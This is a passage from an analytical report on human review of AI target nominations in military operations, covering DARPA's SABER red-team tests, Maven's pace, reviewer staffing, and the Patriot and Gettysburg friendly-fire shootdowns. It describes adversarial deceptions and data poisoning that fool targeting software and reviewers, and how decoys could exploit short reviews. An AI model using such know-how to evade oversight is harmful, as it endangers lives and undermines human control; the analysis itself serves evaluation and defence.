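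Of the nine, four concerned trust in AI, three concerned ethical and social questions, and two concerned human perception. None fell under effects on decisions or under people in the loop, so the breakdown is worse for target review than the total.

The count is probably too low. It depends on a list of machine-learning papers, an automatic comparison of abstracts and a strict standard for "meaningful". Relevant work may appear in medical or psychological journals that the list does not cover. But even if the true count were ten times higher, it would be about 1% of the literature.

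Most of the experiments described earlier tested people with either deceptive images or wrong machine advice, but not both. Zhou and Firestone's volunteers and the specialists who judged altered mammograms saw deceptive images but did not have to accept or reject a machine's advice. The West Point cadets and Rastogi's online workers received wrong machine advice, but about ordinary material. A reviewer under attack faces a deceptive image and a confident wrong label at once, and the two may reinforce each other.

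Fan and colleagues similarly complain that researchers usually test separately whether an attack fools people and whether it fools software, but their own results come from a simulation. They assume that the software is right 80% of the time and the person 90%, that the person and software make mistakes independently, and that attacks never fool the person directly. The simulated person relies on the software while it performs well and stops relying on it after a visible error.

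In this model, attacking more often does not always do more damage, because a person who has lost trust also ignores the next attack. A single attack does the most damage at the end of a sequence. Over ten tasks, the model's formulas imply 1.9 wrong decisions if the attack comes first and 2.8 if it comes last, assuming that it always causes an error. The attack succeeds once in both cases, and the difference of 0.9 comes from ordinary software mistakes that a trusting person accepts. The advantage of waiting would disappear if the software were more accurate than the person. The simulation is still a good reason to test reviewers after a long run of correct nominations, because a test that opens with an obvious deception puts them on guard.

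*DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) simulates a team that is closer to a military one. It includes robot vehicles, an AI agent and an analyst, and an enemy may compromise any of them. The command centre inserts bait tasks, including images with known answers for the analyst, and replaces an analyst whose trust score falls too low. The paper's summary reports about 80% mission success under high attack rates, though its list of contributions gives 60%. Neither figure measures how well a real analyst would do, since the simulated analyst is a set of equations. Replacing the analyst is also a strange response to deception, because a decoy that fools one honest reviewer may well fool the replacement.

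The US Air Force runs exercises with real people and machines, which, confusingly, it also calls DASH. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that AI systems in the 2025 series generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour. That figure doesn't measure how many bad solutions officers would reject if an enemy had fed the machine false data.

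### What a combined exercise should record

Suppose a red team stages 100 deceptions in front of working sensors. Forty cause the software to nominate false targets, and the other 60 produce no nomination. Reviewers catch 25 of the 40, so 15 get through and the combined-system score is 15%.

A test of the software alone would give 40%, and a test of the reviewers alone would give a catch rate of 63%. Both numbers are correct, but a command that used only one of them to choose between systems could easily pick the wrong system, as these invented alternatives show.

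| System | Deceptions that fool the software (of 100) | Caught by reviewers | Deceptions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 40 | 25 (63%) | 15 |
| Better software, more trusting reviewers | 25 | 5 (20%) | 20 |
| Worse software, warier reviewers | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 |

The second system scores best in a software-only test and the third in a reviewer-only test, but both let more deceptions through than the first. Choosing the second is the more likely mistake. Developers can remove the crude errors that reviewers would have caught anyway, and the better test record then makes reviewers less careful with the errors that remain.

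The exercise also needs real targets, to measure false alarms. If the software correctly nominates 200 real vehicles and reviewers block 24 of them, the false alarm rate is 12%. Each decision needs a time stamp, because the catch rate in ten-minute reviews doesn't predict the rate in 20-second ones. A deception should count as caught only when the false target is off the target list. The airport testers used a similar standard, and the analyst's remark about the Minab school would not have met it.

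Exercises are most likely to leave out a comparison with the same reviewers working without the software. Suppose they look at all 100 scenes with no boxes, labels or scores, and mistake 16 decoys for real targets. The total is almost the same as with the software, but the details could be very different:

| Decoys accepted as real | Among the 40 that fool the software | Among the 60 that don't | Total |
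|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Reviewers with the software | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Here the software helps by not nominating 60 of the decoys, but it also persuades reviewers to accept about nine that they would otherwise have rejected. Showing reviewers the raw image first might prevent some of those nine errors. It would not help with the six decoys that look real to people even without the software's influence, because reviewers need evidence from another sensor to identify those. A commander could not tell which remedy to choose from a combined score of 15% alone.

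Reviewers shouldn't judge the same scene twice, since they would remember it. Half of them could see scenes 1 to 50 with the software and 51 to 100 without it, while the others do the reverse. The reviewers should be the people who normally do the work, using their usual screens and working at their usual pace, because specially chosen experts would make the system look safer than it is.

### Staff and money

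The three SABER awards whose amounts are public give some idea of what it costs to build the attacks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports $3.9 million for BAE Systems. BidPulsar, a site that tracks government contracts, lists $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced $4 million for two years of work that includes field tests. The three awards total about $12.6 million, excluding the cost of the government team, the vehicles and the ranges.

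Adding target reviewers would cost much less, because the field work needs to happen only once. Technicians can record the sensor data and the software's output, then replay them to as many reviewers as the command can spare. However, a reviewer who asks for fresh imagery during a replay can receive only what the technicians already recorded.

The larger requirement is reviewers' time. In the example, one in six nominations is false (40 of 240). People who see false targets that often object more readily, so the exercise would probably overstate their catch rate in ordinary work. To make only 2.9% of nominations false, the rate of test images at the European airport, the 40 false ones would have to be spread among about 1,380. A reviewer who handles 50 a day would need nearly 28 working days to see them all. A week like SABER's would give each reviewer about 350 nominations, ten of them false.

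Ten reviewers could share the 40 deceptions, with two or three people judging each one. That would be enough for a rough score for the unit, but not for each reviewer. Even with 100 deceptions, the 95% confidence interval around the combined score of 15% runs from 8% to 22%, by the approximation used earlier. The interval around the reviewers' catch rate is wider, from about 47% to 78%, because only 40 of the deceptions reached them. The red team would need about 680 deceptions with a safeguard and 680 without it to have an 80% chance of confirming that the safeguard had cut the combined score from 15% to 10%.

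Wan and colleagues combine cost and safety into one number for the defender, as ARTE does for the attacker. This can favour the less accurate option, as their own example shows. Over three surveillance tasks, the AI classifies two correctly at a total cost of 0.3, and a person classifies all three correctly at a cost of 3. With 70% of the weight on success and 30% on cost, the AI scores higher despite getting a third of the tasks wrong. Human review scores higher only if success gets more than about 89% of the weight. A commander should see the errors and the staff hours separately, and decide openly how to weigh one against the other.

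### Secrecy and test policy

Everyone at SABER's experiments needs at least a Secret clearance. Secrecy keeps enemies from learning which deceptions worked, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether anything has improved, as with the airport tests of 2015 and 2017. Auditors with clearances could see the full results, as GAO's auditors did for the checkpoint tests. They could then publish how many deceptions the red team tried and whether reviewers took part, without describing the deceptions.

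Tests should give operators less warning than SABER probably will. An operator who travels to a site for a week of attacks expects to be attacked. Airport screeners' scores were inflated when they could recognise a test, and scores from a supervised drone exercise could be inflated for the same reason. Replaying deceptions unannounced in reviewers' ordinary work, under the controls described earlier for injected tests, would measure their performance more accurately.

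DARPA told bidders that making the attacked systems more robust is out of scope for SABER, although the red team will share feedback with the systems' developers. The agency hopes to pass SABER's methods on to other offices, including the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff could apply them to systems that people use to choose targets.

It is unclear whether American test policy now requires a combined score. In March 2025, Bastian described a six-phase Pentagon process for cybersecurity testing that ends with an adversarial assessment. He said that AI security had no equivalent red-team phases and that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. A rule that people and software must be tested together against deception would have been hard to carry out then, and neither his slides nor the question list mentions one. The Pentagon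 may have changed its policy since, but a new rule that applied only to autonomous weapons would still not cover target review, just as the Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not.

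## What the measures cost in speed: strike planning and air defence

Every safeguard described so far takes reviewers' time, and commanders often object that they have none to spare. How much time they have depends on the operation. Planners often choose a building as a target hours or days before the strike, while an air-defence crew may have about a minute to decide whether to shoot.

### The pace of Maven

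Much of what is publicly known about Maven's speed comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of the system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. In these exercises, soldiers practise every step from finding a possible target to firing live rounds at a practice target. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 people in the American cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

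Army leaders hoped that units would go on to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target. If all 20 people did nothing but review, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. The corps held a "1,000 decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023, but the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* gives the exercise's purpose as assuring data readiness, which is different from measuring how many of the decisions were right.

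In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that one unit in a recent exercise had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025). As software shortens the other steps, a review of fixed length takes up more of the total. A ten-minute review adds about 6% to a three-hour process but doubles the length of a ten-minute one, so commanders may come to resent the review even if it takes no longer than before.

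Published accuracy figures are older and less impressive. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps's human analysts. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty ground. Probasco's interviewees noticed a smaller decline when the weather changed, and the developers then improved the algorithm. The soldiers could report the problem because they were comparing the output with what they saw, which is harder to do with 72 seconds for each decision.

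CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the early exercises, but the officials who describe its current speed don't give a current accuracy rate. A 60% identification rate wouldn't show how many nominations are false, because the software can also fail by overlooking objects.

Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, put the total at 2,000 within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. If both figures are right, the pace dropped to roughly 330 targets a day after the first day. DefenseScoop reported that the total had passed 5,500 by 11 March, or about 500 a day over the week after the first 96 hours.

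Maven's capacity may be higher than those rates. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised it from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain, but it cites an anonymous official in Manson's book, so its report isn't independent confirmation.

*90 Second War*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, calculates that people could have had at most 48 seconds to review each target at the opening pace of strikes. The figure matches 12 hours divided by the roughly 900 strikes the article reports for that period. If it was derived that way, it is the average interval between strikes, not a limit on review time. Ten reviewers working in parallel could spend eight minutes on each target at that rate, and they could do much of the work before the first launch.

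### Staff for 1,000 nominations a day

Suppose a command must review 1,000 nominations in 24 hours. The table shows the work this would take under several rules. The review times are illustrative. Twenty seconds is the figure one Israeli officer gave for his own checks, and ten minutes is a round number. The last column assumes reviewers spend half of each shift on images and the rest on breaks, handovers and requests for information.

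| Form of review | Reviewer-hours | People inspecting at any moment | People on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 20 seconds | 5.6 | fewer than 1 | 1 |
| One reviewer, 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 14 |
| Two reviewers, 10 minutes each | 333 | 14 | 28 |
| The same, with 3% injected tests | 343 | 14 | 29 |
| The same, with 10 minutes of arbitration for 22% of nominations | about 380 | 16 | 32 |

Almost all of the increase comes from the longer review and the second reviewer. The tests add only ten hours of work, although other staff have to build them. Arbitration adds about 36 hours if reviewers disagree as often as the two strict reviewers in the earlier examples.

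The 29 people needed for review are under 2% of the 2003 cell, but they outnumber the 20 people with whom Maven reportedly matched that cell's output. A command that assigned some of the staff Maven freed to review could easily fill these posts, but one that has already cut its staff to 20 would have to more than double it. Because the 29 must be present around the clock, eight-hour shifts would require 87 people a day, before allowing for days off.

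Reviewers must also be qualified. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command until 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. New reviewers would have to come from the same small pool of analysts or go through training first.

Harder material would require many more reviewers. If a linguist needs an hour to go through the intercepted calls behind each nomination, two reviewers per nomination and 3% tests would require about 172 people on duty. At the 5,000 images a day that Manson describes, ten-minute reviews would require 143. If nominations rose fivefold and a command kept 29 people, it would in effect cut each review from ten minutes to two, even if the written procedure stayed the same.

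These totals probably understate the work behind 1,000 strikes, because reviewers also examine nominations they reject. No official has published how many nominations reviewers examined before the first day of the Iran war.

### Extra people or extra waiting

A command with enough staff can double the checking without delaying decisions by having two people review each nomination at the same time. If each review takes ten minutes, both are done in ten minutes, but one after the other they take at least twenty.

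| Arrangement | Reviewer time per nomination | Time until a decision |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Two at the same time | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Two in sequence | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Two at the same time, with arbitration | about 22 minutes on average | 10 minutes, or 20 if they disagree |

These are minimum times for reviewers who are free when a nomination arrives. Having both reviewers work at the same time also makes it easier to keep the first verdict from the second reviewer, but both then spend time on nominations that one of them would have rejected anyway. When one objection is enough to block a nomination, reviewing in sequence lets the second reviewer skip those the first rejected, but the second reviewer then knows that the first approved the rest.

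Extra work causes delay when there are too few staff to do it. If only 10 people are inspecting at any moment instead of 14, they finish about 700 of the 1,000 nominations in the first 24 hours. The other 300 take another ten hours, or longer if new ones keep arriving. Injected tests likewise delay real nominations only when there aren't enough people to handle them. But hiring more people doesn't shorten an enforced wait, and the experiments described earlier give only modest support for using one.

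Approval for some targets already takes longer than any of these measures would. The Field Artillery Association article presents it as an achievement that the 18th Airborne Corps completed its approval process for sensitive targets within two hours. Two people could make independent ten-minute checks near the start of that process without necessarily lengthening it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

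Air defence crews have no such spare time. Patriot, a US Army system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. These cases show how people handle a machine's error under extreme time pressure when no enemy is trying to deceive them.

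The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. As it began its descent, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

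The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They interrogated the track electronically with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no answer. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its aircrew didn't know about, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had also never loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters through another battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

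The operators also had reasons to believe the warning. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and watching up to 50 tracks, and that their unit had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. They followed the rules for self-defence. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited.

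The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities* puts the time from the classification to the aircraft's destruction at three minutes. That interval may include more than the crew's decision, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the inquiry's figure of one minute.

After this loss, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to ready. This was meant to give people a second look, but it failed on 2 April. A battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile, the command centre accepted the report, and seconds later another battery reported a missile heading towards it. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". The interceptors destroyed a US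 Navy F/A-18 flying back to its carrier.

Accounts of the last step differ. According to the official summary quoted by the Post, the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the officer in charge only wanted to prepare and told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, which fired the interceptors because the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a later assessment of the shootdowns, also says that radar interference had produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor found the jet while searching for that missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, cautions that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

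On either account, the crews got a second opinion within seconds, and that opinion made things worse. The two batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weak evidence, as were the repeated approvals of a single wrong record at Minab. The standby order also shows the danger of adding a pause mid-war without practising it, because the order put a person back in control only if that person remembered what the word "ready" would do.

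### What commanders and engineers changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The Air Force still held that authority when he wrote in 2017.

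The British reviewers looked for remedies that would work before a crew had to decide. They recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to fix the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed badly in exercises for years. It also called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft and for software, displays and training that give operators more control.

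Hawley reports partial progress. The Army accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, and taught crews to query the software's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training much, and it still reassigned operators before they became proficient. In tests of new software, similar errors still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, which better crew training wouldn't fix.

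Similar problems contributed to another shootdown in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It hit one, whose two crew members ejected, and narrowly missed the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that IFF and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and that the crews had trained together only briefly. After the first report of the engagement, the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", Task & Purpose reports.

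### What fits into a minute

A crew with a one-minute window cannot use most of the five safeguards during the engagement. The table shows what the crew could still do in that time and what has to be done earlier. Its entries are rough judgements based on these cases.

| Safeguard | Within the minute | Beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | A look at the track's speed, height and course | Displays that show these clearly, and practice in doubting the label |
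| Independent second reviewer | Only someone already watching the track with a different sensor | Working links to other radars and headquarters |
| Injected test targets | No | Simulator sessions with false tracks and friendly aircraft whose IFF has failed |
| Workload limits | No, because the enemy decides how many missiles to fire | Short watches and enough trained crews |
| Red-team exercises | No | Trials of crew and software together, followed by changes to both |

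Injected tests belong in a simulator because a false track in a live automatic system can launch a real interceptor, as apparently happened near Karbala. But Hawley warns that it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they most need to intervene.

Commanders can also decide in advance when crews should hold fire. The right rule depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky. If *M* is the number of real missiles, *F* the number of friendly flights, and *f* the chance that a flight sets off a false missile alarm, and the software detects every missile, then

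share of missile alarms that are real = *M* ÷ (*M* + *F* × *f*)

In the first 30 days of the war, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The first row below counts only the two shootdowns as false alarms, though there may have been more that crews didn't act on. The other rows use invented figures.

| Real missiles | Friendly flights | Chance of a false alarm per flight | Alarms that are real |
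|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | 82% |
| 9 | 41,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 18% |
| 900 | 41,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 96% |

Software that is wrong once in a thousand flights would be a good guide in a massive missile attack but a poor one in a war like that of 2003. The Defense Science Board similarly said that largely automatic operation suited heavy attacks but not conditions when many friendly aircraft were flying.

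Holding fire can let more missiles through, because a crew that shoots early may have time for a second shot. Suppose each interceptor hits 80% of the time. Two successive shots would stop 96% of missiles, while a single late shot would stop 80%. Against nine missiles, waiting would let one or two more through but might save one or two aircraft. Against 900, it would let 144 more through. A crew can't weigh these losses in a minute, but a commander can do so before a war and change the rule as the threat changes.

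If crews hold fire on anything in a return corridor, an enemy may try to send missiles through it, so commanders would have to keep the routes secret and change them often.

### The case for speed and the time available

The 2003 record also contains the best argument for automation. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Despite his criticism, Hawley says that a large missile attack requires near-autonomous operation, because operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. People can die because an interceptor was launched too late, just as they can when the wrong target is hit.

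In strike planning, speed matters most against targets that move. A mobile launcher may fire and drive away within minutes. If a ten-minute review lets it escape, it can fire again. Opponents may not accept the same delay. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI in such decisions. Slow analysis also leaves evidence unexamined. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images.

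Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In an eight-hour shift, 3% is about 14 minutes. If software halved the time spent gathering, an analyst would have about four hours for judgement. A command could therefore use faster software and still review targets more slowly, provided it used some of the saved time for checking instead of using all of it to strike more targets.

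Planned strikes often leave time to spread out the reviews. The American process for planning daily air sorties runs on a 72-hour timeline, according to CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's report. If the 1,000 nominations reached reviewers evenly over those three days, two ten-minute reviews each, with 3% tests, would need about 10 people on duty instead of 29. The busiest day of the Iran war was the first, when planners had the most control over when to begin. The time available could still shrink, because CSET suggests using AI to revisit the timeline.

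In *The Hour That Worked*, a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, Burak Oktenli contrasts the opening of that war with the American raid on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Before the raid, planners had matched weapons to targets and checked the intelligence without time pressure, and the bomber crews carried out their decisions. He concedes that a few sites watched for years are an easier problem and that commanders can't script most operations. He insists only that every operation, however fast, should have an identifiable point at which someone has to confirm that the data are still valid.

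That demand is reasonable, though one successful raid on three sites is little evidence about error rates. Oktenli also blames the Minab strike on the compressed schedule, but the wrong record had already passed several reviews in peacetime.

His argument is strongest for alliances. Under NATO's "red card" arrangements, a national commander can refuse to take part in a strike that breaks national rules. That right is worthless if the commander has only seconds to see the target and the evidence. A review interval introduced to catch deception would also give allies a chance to object.

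A command could account for the difference between fixed and moving targets by recording in each nomination when the target is likely to be lost. A bunker would get the full review, and a launcher with its engine running would get a shorter one. An enemy who learned this would build decoys that seem about to leave, since those would get the least scrutiny. To limit that, the command could require a second type of sensor to confirm any target that qualifies for the short review, and rule out the short review where a mistake could kill many civilians. Some real launchers would escape because of these safeguards.
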